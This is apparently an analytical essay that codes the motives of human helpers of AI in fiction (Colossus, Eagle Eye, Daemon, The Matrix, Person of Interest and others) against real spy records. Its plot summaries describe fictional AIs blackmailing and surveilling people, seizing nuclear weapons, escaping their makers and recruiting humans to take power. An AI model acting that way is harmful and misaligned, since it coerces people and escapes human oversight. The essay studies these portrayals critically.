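*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study of the same database, provides a model for the third rule. For details that change over time, such as a spy's marital status or job, Herbig and Wiskoff recorded the situation when the spying began. They also warn that it is hard to be certain afterwards what people intended, and that "they may not even know themselves".

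The coders of Herbig's 209 spies could leave some questions open. If the sources only hinted that a spy had relatives abroad, the coders did not record any. But they recorded a strong motive for every spy, however thin the evidence. The fictional coding also forces a choice, so its totals will look more certain than the judgements behind them.

### From seven categories to four letters

Comparing fictional helpers with real spies requires fitting Herbig's seven motive categories into MICE. The table pools all 209 spies and sorts them by strong motive.

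| Database category | Letter | Share of spies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | M | 49% |
| Divided loyalties | I | 25% |
| Coercion | C | 2% |
| Disgruntlement, thrills, recognition | E | 15% |
| Ingratiation | None | 9% |

The first three rows are straightforward. What counts as ego is a matter of choice. Disgruntlement and thrills are usually included, but Herbig uses "ego" only for recognition, which covers ambition at work and the wish to make a mark, and even then prefers the word "recognition". On that strict reading, ego falls to 1% and "none" rises to 23%. If ingratiation is counted as ego instead, as Charney and Irvin would count it, ego rises to 24% and "none" falls to zero. A finding that fiction has too much or too little ego therefore depends partly on how disgruntlement and ingratiation are classified. Findings about money, ideology and coercion don't depend on this choice.

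Lesser motives are harder to combine, because a spy can be both disgruntled and eager for recognition, and Herbig's totals don't show how many were both. Ego, as a main or lesser motive, could have played a part for as few as 59 of the 209 spies (28%) or as many as 111 (53%).

### A worked case: Case in *Neuromancer*

Case, the hero of William Gibson's novel, is a hacker who once stole from an employer. In revenge, the employer damaged his nervous system so that he can no longer connect his mind to cyberspace, the novel's shared world of data. He now scrapes a living as a hustler in Chiba, Japan, in debt and on drugs. Molly, a hired fighter, brings him to Armitage, who has a psychological profile of him. According to the profile, Case's recklessness will probably kill him within a month.

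Armitage offers to repair the damage if Case will hack for him, and Case agrees. After the operation, Case pays off the last of his debt with Armitage's money, according to LitCharts' *Neuromancer*, an online study guide. Armitage tells him only later that the surgeons also planted fifteen sacs of toxin in the lining of his arteries. The sacs are slowly dissolving, and the toxin is the one that crippled him before. Armitage will have them removed if Case finishes the job.

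Case doesn't yet know who his employer is. Wintermute, an AI that belongs to a rich family, has built a new personality on what was left of Armitage, a broken army officer. Wintermute is half of a larger mind and has a built-in need to merge with the other half, which the law forbids. It needs people to break in for it. In terms of the recruitment cycle, the profile is the assessment, the cure is the pitch, and the sacs are a brutal kind of handling. Armitage is a false flag, though he hardly knows it.

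A coder can justify choosing money as Case's motive because he accepted the offer before he knew of any threat. His cure was payment in kind, and Charney and Irvin include needing money for a spouse's operation under the money motive. The KGB likewise paid Ames first and could threaten him only afterwards.

There is also a good argument for coding Case's motive as coercion. According to Armitage's profile, Case has little loyalty to an employer, so he might have left after the cure that got him to start if the sacs hadn't kept him there. LitCharts, discussing a later chapter, says that Molly works for Armitage because she loves the job, a hired gang works for pay, and Case works because of the sacs. One reader can easily hold both views. In the lecture notes *Neuromancer Part 2*, Dean Taciuch, who teaches at George Mason University, calls the sacs "Blackmail" but also includes Case among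 the people Armitage has "hired".

Neither motive explains Case's behavior in the later chapters well. When he thinks of giving up despite the sacs, he continues out of curiosity and love of the work, according to LitCharts. When an ally offers to take him to safety, he stays, partly because of the sacs but mostly, according to LitCharts, because he has come to care about Molly. After Armitage dies, Case fears that nobody else can remove the poison, and he doesn't trust Wintermute to do it. He still completes the break-in, driven partly by rage at having been manipulated, according to EBSCO's summary.

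Under the third rule, his strong motive is money, because that is why he began. Coercion is a lesser motive, and so is ego, the closest category to his love of the work. His attachment to Molly goes under "none". The rule decides how to code him, but it doesn't show that the other coder misread the book. Under a rule based on why helpers stay, his strong motive would have been coercion.

### What one disagreement does to a count

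Each entry is a twentieth of the fictional sample, so reclassifying Case from money to coercion lowers the money share by five percentage points and raises the coercion share by five. Reclassifying one real spy in Herbig's database changes a share by half a point.

Doubtful coding affects the comparison most for coercion, because coercion is so rare in the real record. A random sample of twenty of the 209 real spies would include three or more coerced spies less than 1% of the time, so three coerced helpers in the fictional sample would look like a striking excess. But if two of them were as doubtful as Case, a second coder could reduce the number to one, and about 40% of random samples of real spies would include at least one coerced spy.

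Entries with a doubtful motive should be given both possible codes. A difference between fictional helpers and real spies is credible only if it remains when every doubtful entry is switched to its other code.

### A precedent: *Untold AI*

Chris Noessel, who writes the website Sci-fi Interfaces, tried something similar with a different question. In his series of posts *Untold AI* (2018), he asked which stories about AI were missing from film and television. The project began at a retreat in Norway, where workshop members listed every on-screen AI they could think of. Noessel added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb, bringing the list to 119 films, series and single episodes.

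For each title, he asked what a viewer would conclude about AI and tagged it with one or more of 35 "takeaways". The most common was that AI will be a useful servant. He then condensed a handful of AI manifestos, by groups concerned with its long-term effects, into a list of imperatives, and linked the two lists wherever a takeaway was relevant to an imperative.

Twelve takeaways matched nothing the experts worried about. *Untold AI* explains some of them as plot conveniences, such as the ideas that a machine will suddenly develop feelings or will learn to value life by watching humans. Twenty-nine imperatives appeared in no film or series, according to the overview poster Noessel presents in *Untold AI video*. One was that an AI must be able to explain its decisions.

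Noessel was comparing fiction with what experts recommend. Spy records are a firmer basis for comparison because they document what people did. His tags also describe whole stories, and none describes why a human helps a machine. The closest two, deception and control of money, are about how an AI gets its way with people. Deception ranked fourth of the 35 tags in frequency, and control of money ranked 31st. This hints that screenwriters seldom think of an AI as paying people, although a film can include a bribe without making it the lesson.

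He acknowledges the weaknesses and calls the tagging "much more of a craft than a science". He counted 27 missing imperatives before adding Google's AI principles and a manifesto he had helped to write, and 29 afterwards. That manifesto had more connections than any other. He also notes that long franchises such as *The Terminator* carry too much weight because each film counts separately.

The sample of helpers has the same fault. Nine of its twenty entries come from *Daemon*, *Eagle Eye*, *Person of Interest* and the two Colossus novels, so almost half of it reflects a few writers' ideas of why people do things.

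### What a hand-picked sample cannot show

Only six of the sixteen works appear in Noessel's survey. Of the other ten, five are prose fiction, one is a play, and three came out after 2018. The tenth, *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, belongs to the Terminator franchise, but Noessel missed it even though he used several sources and covered 119 titles. A list of sixteen works chosen by hand will miss far more, and its gaps are unlikely to be random. It favours stories with memorable helpers, and someone choosing examples to think about motives will tend to pick varied ones, so rare motives may look more common than they are in fiction as a whole. The sample can show that a motive occurs in well-known stories and how each story makes it work. It can't show what share of all fictional helpers have that motive, or whether that share has changed since 1920.

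The two sets also include different kinds of people. Herbig and Wiskoff left out anyone who had mishandled secrets without evidence that they intended to spy, but the fictional set includes the staff in *Avogadro Corp*, who do not know that a program is directing them. Their closest real counterparts are the unwitting disposable recruits in Europe, whose motives other researchers counted using different rules.

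Occupation also affects the comparison. About half of the 150 spies in the 2002 study were in the armed forces. Among those who professed a single motive, three-quarters of the military spies but only a quarter of the civilians named money. Hardly any of the twenty fictional helpers is a serving soldier. If few of them act for money, their occupations could be part of the reason.

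## Which fictional helpers of AI are bought or threatened?

Seven of the twenty fictional helpers come from stories in which a machine influences people mainly through threats or rewards. The table classifies them by the rules above. "Other code" is a different strong motive that a second coder could reasonably choose, and "none" marks a motive outside MICE.

| Helper | Strong motive | Other code | Lesser motives | Witting? | Approached or volunteer? |
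|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbin | Coercion | None | – | Yes | Approached |
| Jerry Shaw | Coercion | – | – | Not at first | Approached |
| Rachel Holloman | Coercion | – | – | Not at first | Approached |
| Gragg | Ego | – | Money | Yes | Approached, through a test |
| Mosely | Money | Coercion | Coercion, none | Yes | Approached |
| Anderson | Ego | – | Money | Yes | Approached |
| Cypher | Money | Ego | Ego | Yes | Unclear |

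### Forbin and Colossus

In D. F. Jones's novel, Charles Forbin has designed Colossus, a computer in the Rocky Mountains built to control the nuclear weapons of a future North American state. The President gives it permanent control because he expects that a machine without emotions, which nobody can break into, will keep the country safer than people could. Colossus's later threats depend on that decision. USC Scalar's *Colossus*, a university page about the film, notes that the audience has to accept that both superpowers have given computers irrevocable control of their missiles.

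Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. In the novel Forbin agrees, because the request seems to fit the machine's job of defending the country. The computers soon exchange ideas too fast for anyone to follow, and the alarmed governments cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to stop it until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but thousands of people die anyway. From then on Colossus watches Forbin through cameras and microphones and uses him as its go-between with humanity. It orders him to build an even more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, whose residents have to leave. In the film the site is Crete, which has half a million people.

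Colossus controls Forbin by making him fear for strangers, not for himself. Forbin is too useful to kill, unlike his Soviet counterpart, whom the computers judge redundant. In the film, Soviet agents murder the counterpart because the machines threaten to fire a missile at Moscow. Near the end of the novel, Colossus destroys Los Angeles to punish an act of sabotage, and Forbin begs the machine to kill him. The blackmailers in Herbig's records, by contrast, threatened a spy's relatives or reputation. A threat to strangers would have been useless against someone as callous as Gragg, the hacker in *Daemon*.

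Forbin resists more than the coerced recruits in Burkett's account, who do only the minimum. He obeys openly while secretly organising resistance. He tells Colossus that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress, and the two use their nights alone to pass messages. In an exchange quoted on TCM's web page *The Forbin Project*, Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires sex. He answers every night, but the computer points out that it did not ask what he wants, and they settle on four.

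In the film, the resistance plans to have technicians replace the warheads' triggers with fakes over three years while appearing to maintain the missiles. This is a good example of coerced people doing bad work on purpose while they wait for a way out. Some of the programmers also try a quicker method, feeding Colossus a modified test program that should overload it. The computer survives, has them executed, has their bodies left outside their workplace for a day and names their replacements. The slower plan fails too. Colossus reveals that it has been watching and detonates two missiles as punishment.

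Unlike a real coerced recruit, Forbin has nobody to report to, because the governments have surrendered too. Metsavas, the Estonian officer whom Russian agents trapped in Smolensk, could have gone to his own country's security service at any time in about ten years. Colossus also has no need for secrecy and announces its terms in a worldwide broadcast. Forbin is more like an official in an occupied country than a blackmailed spy.

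Colossus expects to need the threats only for a while. According to TCM, the computer promises in the broadcast to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and predicts that people will defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". This reverses the usual order in espionage, where the handler pays first and may never have to threaten. Forbin replies "Never!", but the novel ends with "Never?", and in the sequel many people worship the machine.

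Forbin's code is open to doubt because it depends on when he began helping Colossus. His most useful act for Colossus was agreeing to the link, which he did before anyone had threatened him and because he thought it was his job. A coder who counts that as the start of his help would choose "none". Coercion is the better choice because Forbin did not begin to carry out Colossus's own aims until the missiles were in the air. In the film, the President approves the link, so a coder who had seen only the film would have less reason for doubt.

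### Jerry and Rachel in *Eagle Eye*

The computer in *Eagle Eye* is ARIIA, a secret Pentagon intelligence system. It advised the government to call off an operation in Balochistan, but the government went ahead, and American citizens died as a result. ARIIA concludes that it must remove the President and nearly everyone in the line of succession, and it cites the Declaration of Independence as justification. It plans to set off an explosive at the State of the Union address, leaving the Secretary of Defense, who had agreed with its advice, to take over.

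Ethan Shaw, an Air Force officer, has blocked ARIIA's plan with a biometric lock. ARIIA kills him in a car crash and needs his identical twin, Jerry, a Stanford dropout who works in a copy shop, to open it. Real handlers also look first for people with access, but Jerry doesn't know that he has any.

ARIIA then makes him vulnerable. A large sum of money appears in his bank account, and he finds guns and bomb-making materials in his flat. A woman's voice on the telephone warns him that the FBI is coming and tells him to run. He doesn't believe it, and the FBI arrests him, so the voice arranges his escape. The handlers in Wilder's account "ripen" a crisis that already exists, but ARIIA creates the whole crisis. ARIIA also wants the FBI to find the money, whereas a real handler wants a spy's payment hidden.

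In *Eagle Eye*, Rachel Holloman is a single mother whose son is on a train to Washington with his school band. According to the synopsis on Apple TV's page for the film, neither she nor Jerry wants to obey the voice, but it threatens to kill the boy. The threat works because ARIIA, the AI speaking to them, keeps showing what it can do. In a scene quoted on Movie Mistakes' page for the film, Rachel asks whether the people behind the voice could derail a train. Jerry, who has watched every traffic light change to let them through, thinks they could.

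Jerry and Rachel cannot safely do the minimum, because ARIIA follows them through phones, cameras and road signs and would notice at once if they slowed down. Colossus has similar powers over Forbin. Burkett says that coerced recruits do as little as they can, but he is describing people whom a handler sees for an hour every few weeks. Coercion is far more effective in both stories than in Burkett's account because the machine has almost total surveillance.

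ARIIA also leaves Jerry no way out by framing him, because the FBI thinks he is a terrorist. He turns against ARIIA once an FBI agent, Tom Morgan, becomes convinced that he is innocent and gives him a gun and an identity card to get into the Capitol. Jerry fires into the air to stop the band, whose music would have set off the explosive, and the Secret Service shoots and wounds him. Only the threat ties Jerry to ARIIA, whereas Metsavas was also tied to the Russians through his father, who worked for them too.

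ARIIA's speed is less realistic. Metsavas's handlers began with harmless questions, whereas ARIIA has Jerry and Rachel committing serious crimes within hours. But it does divide its work as the organisers of sabotage in Europe do. A gemcutter sets the explosive in a necklace, another man hides the trigger in the boy's trumpet, and Rachel wears the necklace to the Capitol without knowing what it is.

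ARIIA eventually tells the pair that it has "activated" them under the government's constitutional power to call up civilians for national defence. They already want to escape, and this appeal to duty doesn't change their minds, so neither is coded with ideology as a lesser motive. Rachel is coded as coerced rather than "none", even though she is protecting her son, because the danger to him comes from the handler and Herbig counts threats to a spy's relatives as coercion.

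The film grew out of an idea of Steven Spielberg's, inspired by Isaac Asimov's short story *All the Troubles of the World*, in which a boy follows a computer's instructions because he wants to help his father and doesn't understand what the instructions will lead to. The screenwriters replaced his love and ignorance with a threat to a child. Both coerced strangers come from the same script, so they are weaker evidence about fiction in general than characters from two separate films would be.

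### *Daemon*: one program, every lever

Matthew Sobol, a rich designer of online games in Daniel Suarez's novel, dies of brain cancer at 34. A program he left behind, called the Daemon, finds his obituary on the internet and starts to run. No human controls it, because only Sobol could have. The plot summary on Suarez's website mentions programs that moved money, recruited people and killed. The Daemon does not seem to learn much. *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), a review of the novel and its sequel by the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that Sobol tried to foresee everything his opponents might do and wrote a response to each possibility.

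The Daemon gets its money by extortion. After breaking into a company's computers, it tells the managers to accept some rules and give up a small percentage of their revenue, or lose all their data, including backups. According to Palo Alto Networks, many refuse and the Daemon wipes them out, but thousands pay. The Daemon uses this income to pay its recruits.

Governments are vulnerable to threats too. The Daemon plants evidence that it is a hoax, invented for profit by Peter Sebeck, the detective who investigated its first murders. Officials know that Sebeck is innocent, but they rush his trial and execute him because they fear what the Daemon would otherwise do to the companies it has infected.

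The Daemon treats recruits differently when it wants to keep them. Brian Gragg is a hacker and identity thief who has already let his partner in crime die in his place. He finds a hidden level in one of Sobol's games and works through its tests, although they can kill him. One test leads him to a remote building, where he cracks the password of a wireless network and breaks into the computers behind it. Palo Alto Networks says the same steps with the same tools could have worked in 2006. As his reward, Gragg becomes one of the Daemon's most important operatives, under the name Loki.

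The Daemon follows the recruitment cycle without most of the officers. It spots candidates through the game, since players who organise large groups already have useful skills, and assesses them through tests. Unlike the officers Burkett criticises, it looks for ability before weakness.

Ego strongly motivates Gragg. He takes the tests for the challenge, before anyone has offered him anything, and he already makes a living from stolen identities. The power he gets afterwards suits him. He later infiltrates the government's task force against the Daemon and, when its staff discover him, launches an attack that kills most of them.

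Anji Anderson's case is less violent and closer to those in the spy records. She is a television reporter whose bosses wanted her on screen for her looks, gave her trivial stories and then fired her. The Daemon gives her stories that matter, and her reports help to frame Sebeck. She eventually becomes the Daemon's public voice. She gains a job as well as attention, but money is a lesser motive than recognition, because she could have found a salary elsewhere and had lacked recognition for years. Many real spies also resent their employers, though resentment is usually not their main motive.

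Charles Mosely, a former drug dealer, is in prison for murder. The Daemon alters his records so that the prison system moves him to minimum security and then releases him. He gets a new identity and travels to an office the Daemon controls, where it questions him before taking him on as one of its killers. He asks only that the Daemon find and protect his missing son, Ray, and it sends the boy to a family of its operatives, who will raise and educate him.

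Freedom counts as payment in kind, so Mosely's strong motive is money. But according to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, when he hesitates, the Daemon warns that it could easily send him back to prison, perhaps with a record as a child molester. A coder who thinks this warning makes him start work would choose coercion. *Neuromancer* also has a gift followed by a threat to undo it, as the surgeons who cure Case also plant the toxin.

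Mosely asked for protection for his son, Ray, which is a benefit. But the Daemon's people now have Ray in their care, so Mosely would be taking a great risk if he left. Metsavas understood his handlers' polite questions about his parents to imply a similar risk.

A 2010 review on the personal website Fourmilab argues that the Daemon would hardly need its threats. The reviewer notes that clever people spend a lot of time on online games for imaginary rewards, and doubts that helpers would be scarce if the wealth and power were real. The European sabotage cases partly support this, since small payments and game-like tasks were enough to attract some recruits. But the researchers could count only people who had agreed, so their figures don't show how many refused.

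### Rank and reputation in *Freedom™*

In the sequel, many of the Daemon's operatives live in self-sufficient communities, and money matters less than status. They earn levels by completing tasks called quests, and higher levels give them better equipment and more power over the network. They also rate one another, so each member has a reputation as well as a level.

Special glasses let the Daemon's operatives recognise one another and see the network's data laid over the real world. This makes rank a much more valuable reward than it could be to a real spy. Penkovsky couldn't have shown anyone in Moscow the photograph of himself in American uniform that he asked for, but the operatives can show off to hundreds of people who understand what a level means.

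Letting recruits know about one another is also bad security, and real services try to prevent it. In the novel, the Daemon's enemies get into its network by recruiting homeless teenagers. The enemies' commander, known only as the Major, then traps Gragg with a ring that seems to be a valuable prize and steals his network identity.

Reputation also works as a punishment. Gragg has reached level 56, but the other members dislike him because he is cruel. When he attacks the enemy's base and kills civilians along with the guards, they give him many bad ratings. A computer-generated copy of a dead FBI agent, whom the members admire, asks him to stop. When he refuses, it cuts him to level 10. Losing his power breaks him, and other members come to help him. A real handler can stop a recruit's pay, as the American officers in Burkett's article did, but can't easily turn the recruit's friends against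 him.

Other people join because the network solves a problem for them. Hank Fossen, an Iowa farmer, faces a lawsuit from a seed company that has been planting its own patented crops on his land. His daughter Jenna, who has already joined, tells him that the network will end the lawsuit. Fossen, who was not looking for a cause, is a little like the spies in Herbig's records who were recruited by relatives, except that he is offered legal help.

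Sebeck takes longer to accept the Daemon. After faking his execution, it gives him a quest to prove that humanity deserves its freedom. The sequel's publisher, Penguin Random House, calls him the Daemon's "most powerful, though reluctant, operative". The Major captures him and offers him his old life as a detective, husband and father in return for information. Sebeck refuses, and eventually decides that the Daemon is not a threat.

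Sebeck's change of mind is nothing like the behaviour of Jerry Shaw, who turns on his handler at the first chance. Such changes are also hard to find in the spy records, where coerced people tend to stay resentful. Sebeck's may reflect Suarez's politics more than the effects of coercion. Palo Alto Networks reads the two novels as an attack on governments and their corporate sponsors, and a reader who shares that view will want Sebeck to change his mind. Sebeck is not in the sample of twenty, which already has three people from *Daemon*, but adding him would give it another coerced helper.

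### Cypher's price

Cypher, in *The Matrix*, betrays his friends in exchange for a comfortable life. The machines have trapped most of humanity in a simulated world, and Cypher is one of the few who have escaped. He now lives on a cold ship, eats tasteless food and takes orders from Morpheus, his captain. Over a steak inside the simulation, he makes a deal with Agent Smith, a program that hunts rebels. The dialogue is in Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Matrix (1999)*. Cypher wants the machines to put his body back into the simulation, erase his memory and make him rich and important, "like an actor". In return, Smith wants the access codes to the rebels' main computer. Cypher doesn't know them, but he offers to hand over Morpheus, who does.

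Cypher's comfort and riches count as money even though they are simulated. But while he is killing the crew, he tells Trinity that he is tired of the war, the cold and the food, and "most of all" of Morpheus, who he says tricked them. A coder who believed him would choose ego, which includes resentment of a boss. The rule against later speeches rightly excludes this one, since Cypher has reason to blame someone else while he is committing murder. Ego is still a secondary motive, because he asked Smith to make him important.

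When *The Matrix* first shows Smith and Cypher negotiating, they have almost reached a deal, so it is unclear who approached whom. Smith needs a traitor and could have recruited Cypher, but Cypher has regretted his escape for nine years and could have volunteered.

His price is far above what real spies get, which is usually a modest sum or nothing. Kampiles sold the satellite manual for $3,000. The other fictional rewards are also large enough to change a life. Case has his nervous system repaired, Mosely gets out of prison and Anderson gets a new career.

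Fictional payments are also easier to hide. Real handlers have to disguise them, as Kuo did when he paid Fondren for "opinion papers", and a spy who suddenly has money must explain it to colleagues and banks. The Daemon controls hundreds of companies, so its payments could pass for wages. Cypher's reward would exist only inside the simulation, where the other rebels would be unlikely to find it. He also wants to forget the deal, so he would not have to keep it secret.

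Cypher's request that the machines erase his memory would leave him no way to enforce the bargain, because he couldn't tell afterwards whether he had got what he asked for. Similarly, Bazna, the valet in Ankara, didn't know that Germany was paying him in forged banknotes. Cypher, by contrast, knows that the steak isn't real and wants it anyway. He never collects, because Tank, a crewman he has shot and left for dead, kills him first.

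## Which fictional helpers of AI act from belief or vanity?

Unlike Cypher, several fictional helpers care a great deal whether the machines deserve to win, but they believe different things. Some worship a machine as a god. Some think machines would govern people better than people do, and would accept any machine that was good enough. Others are devoted to one AI, much as a person is to a friend, and would fight a rival AI that offered the same government. MICE classes all of these beliefs as ideology. Vanity is a simpler motive, though some helpers who look like believers turn out to want admiration.

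### Worshippers of Colossus

*The Fall of Colossus* takes place five years after the computer Colossus seized the world's nuclear weapons. It has ended war and poverty, and it beheads people who plot against it. Hachette's summary of the novel describes the Sect, whose members worship the computer, enforce its word and hunt for traitors. The original jacket text, which appears on the novel's Goodreads review page, calls Forbin their Pope. He alone may enter the room where Colossus speaks.

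The strong motive of the Sect's members is ideology. The plot suggests that they don't join out of fear, unlike some people who joined the ruling party in real dictatorships. Forbin despises the cult, yet Colossus keeps him as Director of Staff. One reviewer on Goodreads says that Colossus has allowed the Sect to spread, which is different from ordering people to join. Ambition may also motivate some members, since one of the founders, Galin, was an administrator called Alex Grey before he took a new name.

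The Sect's zeal leads to Colossus's destruction. Its members arrest Forbin's wife, Cleo, who belongs to a secret resistance. Colossus sends her for three months to a centre in Tahiti, where it studies emotion by testing whether a captive woman will come to love a man who rapes her. Forbin, the one man Colossus trusts, has reconciled himself to the computer's rule, but when a colleague, Edward Blake, tells him what is happening to Cleo, he agrees to help destroy it. He travels in disguise to Newfoundland and New York to collect a mathematical problem, which Martians transmit to him by radio. Blake feeds the problem to Colossus, and it breaks down.

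### Goodlife

In Fred Saberhagen's stories, berserkers are intelligent war machines, left over from a conflict between two alien species, that are trying to destroy all life. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* credits Saberhagen with introducing the term in 1963 and calls the machines a significant icon of science fiction. The berserkers sometimes need people to spy on other people. They call those who help them "goodlife" and everyone else "badlife".

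In the essay *Man v Machine*, Tabler calls goodlife the most disturbingly fascinating part of the series and lists their motives as ideology, intimidation and threats. The last two are forms of coercion, and fear is also the most common motive in the stories.

Greenleaf, in the 1974 story *Wings Out of Shadow* (published online by Baen), is a good example. Berserkers have captured a small warship that was protecting the *Hope*, a vessel carrying much of a planet's population to safety. Greenleaf's job is to make a captured historian, Ian Malori, help turn the warship's nine fighters against the *Hope*. He calls the machine "sir", and it reminds him that failure will bring "unpleasant stimuli". He wants his death to be quick and painless, and not too soon, and he hopes Malori's cooperation will help his own career.

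Greenleaf also has something like a creed. He tells Malori that governments, parties, corporations and causes use people up and drop them, whereas berserkers kill a good servant cleanly. His strong motive is coercion, since the machine offers him only a later and easier death. A coder who took the creed at face value would choose ideology, but Greenleaf is speaking to a prisoner whom he wants to frighten and persuade. He is more energetic than Burkett's coerced recruits, perhaps because the berserkers kill servants who are no longer useful.

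Other goodlife never chose a side. According to a reader on Goodreads, the 1963 story "Goodlife" is about a man who was born inside a berserker and has known no other life. He can hardly betray humanity because he has never belonged to it, whereas everyone in Herbig's database of American spies had a country to betray.

The law in these stories does not distinguish much between motives. In Saberhagen's *Some Events At the Templar Radiant*, the scientist Georgicus Sabel secretly revives a damaged berserker because its memory may hold observations that would fill a gap of several centuries in his data. He does not want to serve the machine and thinks he is interrogating it. But willing service to the berserkers carries the death penalty, and the authorities would treat his experiment as strong evidence of it.

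The berserker offers Sabel information in exchange for lives to destroy. He brings it a laboratory animal, but it wants a human being, and he refuses. He has his own computer work out how to disable the berserker's basic command for thirty years. He reconnects the berserker in the tunnel where he found it, and it tells him that it must now obey. Within moments he hears grinding in the rock and learns that it is trying to restore its own power supply. It stops when he tells it to, then fills his recorder with nonsense, and he realises that he never explicitly ordered it to supply the records in a usable form.

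Sabel is much more like a real insider than Greenleaf. He has a laboratory, a private flyer and the trust of his colleagues. He orders a part from the workshops in a way that leaves no record, and he forbids his computer to store the word "berserker". He also has a grievance against the officials who control captured berserker parts. They have ignored his requests for years, and he thinks they envy his success. A coder would probably classify his motive as ego.

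Some goodlife are devout. In the novel *Berserker's Planet* (1975), a crippled berserker has hidden on a remote world for about five centuries, and a cult has grown up there that honours death as the only god. The high priest is a true believer, but the warriors are recruited under a false flag. They fight to the death in a tournament for a god called Thorun, without knowing what the priest really serves. Members of the Sect live in peace and plenty under Colossus, whereas the priest's god intends to kill him.

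The sample treats goodlife as one entry. Its strong motive is coercion, because most goodlife cooperate to stay alive a little longer, but a second coder could defend coding it as ideology.

### Greer, Root and the rival machines

In *Person of Interest*, the programmer Harold Finch has built the Machine, which analyses surveillance data for the US government and predicts terrorist attacks. John Greer, a former MI6 officer who runs a private company, Decima, tries to capture the Machine with a computer virus. When that fails, he obtains a rival system, Samaritan, and arranges for it to receive the government's data. When Samaritan asks for his commands, Greer answers that the real question is what it commands him and his colleagues to do.

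Greer believes that a sufficiently intelligent machine should rule. His loyalty can't be to Samaritan in particular, because he wanted a different AI and settled for Samaritan. The episode "The Cold War" (2014) explains his belief with flashbacks to 1973, when he was a young officer. He discovers that his superior, Blackwood, is working for the Soviet Union, much as Philby did, and kills him. Greer gives up on countries altogether, whereas real officers who lost faith in their own side usually had another side to go to, as Gordievsky did when he became disillusioned with the Soviet system and helped the British.

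Greer recruits other people by deceiving them. Peter Collier leads Vigilance, a group that attacks government surveillance. He joined the cause after his brother died because of a mistaken accusation of terrorism. Greer eventually tells him that Decima sent the anonymous messages that drew him in. Decima built up Vigilance so that a bombing blamed on it would frighten officials into giving Samaritan the data. Collier acts from sincere belief, but he helps create the most powerful surveillance system in the world. The KGB officers who, according to Petkus, posed as Israelis exploited loyalty in the same way.

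Samaritan also recruits a gifted mathematics student, Claire Mahoney, with a hunt for hidden puzzles, much as the Daemon tests Gragg.

Root, a hacker and contract killer whose real name is Samantha Groves, kidnaps Finch to find the Machine and free it from human control. She thinks of people as "bad code". As a girl in Texas, she saw a man drive off with her best friend and told a librarian, who did not believe her. The friend never came home. Like Greer, Root turns to a machine after people fail her. Greenleaf makes a similar complaint about human masters, though he had much less choice.

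After the Machine is free, it speaks to Root directly and she becomes its representative. Root calls the Machine "she" and obeys it even when it restrains her from killing. She doesn't want AIs in general to rule, and she spends the last two seasons fighting Samaritan. In the hundredth episode she dies protecting Finch, and the Machine takes her voice.

Root's devotion to one AI, the Machine, resembles ingratiation, and people attached to a real chatbot can feel something similar. But she kidnaps Finch before the Machine has spoken to her. She begins because of a belief about the worth of people and machines, so her strong motive is ideology, though a second coder could reasonably choose "none".

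The Machine's most useful early helpers work for wages, not out of belief. Because Finch programmed it to erase its memories every night, the Machine invents a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, and sets up an office where staff spend their days typing its printed memories back in. They don't know what the text is. The sample includes only Greer and Root from this series, and adding the office staff would raise the number of both paid and unwitting helpers.

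### What Gabriel wants

The Entity, in the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, is an AI that has escaped its makers and can falsify anything on a network. In *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), its lieutenant is Gabriel, a killer from the hero Ethan Hunt's past, who acts on its predictions and behaves like its prophet. He is looking for a key that leads to its original source code, which could be used to control or destroy it.

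Gabriel's faith in the Entity's predictions turns one of his own fighters, Paris, against him. The Entity tells him that she will betray him because Hunt has spared her life, so Gabriel stabs her before she can. She survives, saves Hunt and tells him where the key leads, and in the next film she fights on Hunt's side. The handlers Wilder describes worsen a crisis to win a recruit, whereas Gabriel's suspicion creates a crisis and loses him Paris.

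In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity has dropped Gabriel after he failed to deliver the key. He tries to take control of the Entity with software he steals from Hunt's team, whereas a devout follower might try to win back its favour or accept its judgement. His strong motive is ego, because what he does after his dismissal is the best evidence of what he wanted from the job. But neither film shows how the Entity recruited him. He may have believed in it at first and changed when it rejected him, so ideology is the other possible code.

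The Entity has true believers as well. By the second film a doomsday cult supports it, and some members work in governments and armed forces. One attacks Hunt aboard an American submarine, and another tries to shoot the President in her bunker. These members are probably closer to real ideological spies than anyone else in the two films, because they hold positions of trust while serving something else. But they have almost no lines, so a coder could judge their motives only from the attacks.

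### Baltar's favour

Gaius Baltar, a famous computer scientist in *Battlestar Galactica*, commits the worst betrayal in the sample without knowing it. Humanity built robots called Cylons, which rebelled and then disappeared for forty years. Baltar's beautiful lover helps him write navigation software for the human fleet, and he lets her into the defence network, thinking she works for a contractor that wants an advantage in bidding. She is a Cylon, and nobody yet knows that Cylons can look human. She leaves backdoors in the software, which let the Cylons shut down most of the fleet while they destroy twelve planets with nuclear weapons.

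The rule for unwitting helpers classifies him by why he does the favour. He wants to please his lover and to be the genius who wrote the program, although she did much of the work. He also assumes he is too important for the rules about access to apply to him. Ego is his strong motive, and the alternative is "none". The closest real parallel is Donald Keyser, whose lover also deceived him.

When Number Six tells Baltar she is a Cylon, just before the bombs fall, his first reaction is to try to phone his lawyer. Self-preservation explains most of what he does next, including hiding his part in the attack for years, but it does not explain the betrayal, which came before he had anything to hide.

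His later betrayals have different motives. Soon after reading a letter in which the President, who expects to die, sets out his faults, he sends a nuclear warhead to a Cylon woman hiding in the fleet, out of disgruntlement mixed with attachment. Later, as president of a settlement under Cylon occupation, he signs an order for executions with a gun at his head. In the last season he leads a small cult. Each of these scenes would lead to a different coding, so the rule is to code helpers by how they began. The motives of real spies such as Ames changed in a similar way.

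### Wings for errands

In the comedy *Mrs. Davis* (2023), an app called Mrs. Davis advises and comforts most of the world's people through an earpiece. It also gives them errands, called quests, and the most helpful users receive a pair of wings that other users can see through their phones. The errands are often kind. Some users pass on the app's words to people who refuse to wear the earpiece, and others carry out elaborate deceptions at its request.

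In the TV series *Mrs. Davis*, the main character, Simone, is a nun who hates the AI app of the same name. The app recruits her to find the Holy Grail by promising to grant any wish, and she wishes for it to shut down. Spy records contain no similar case of a recruit who agreed to work for a service in return for its closure.

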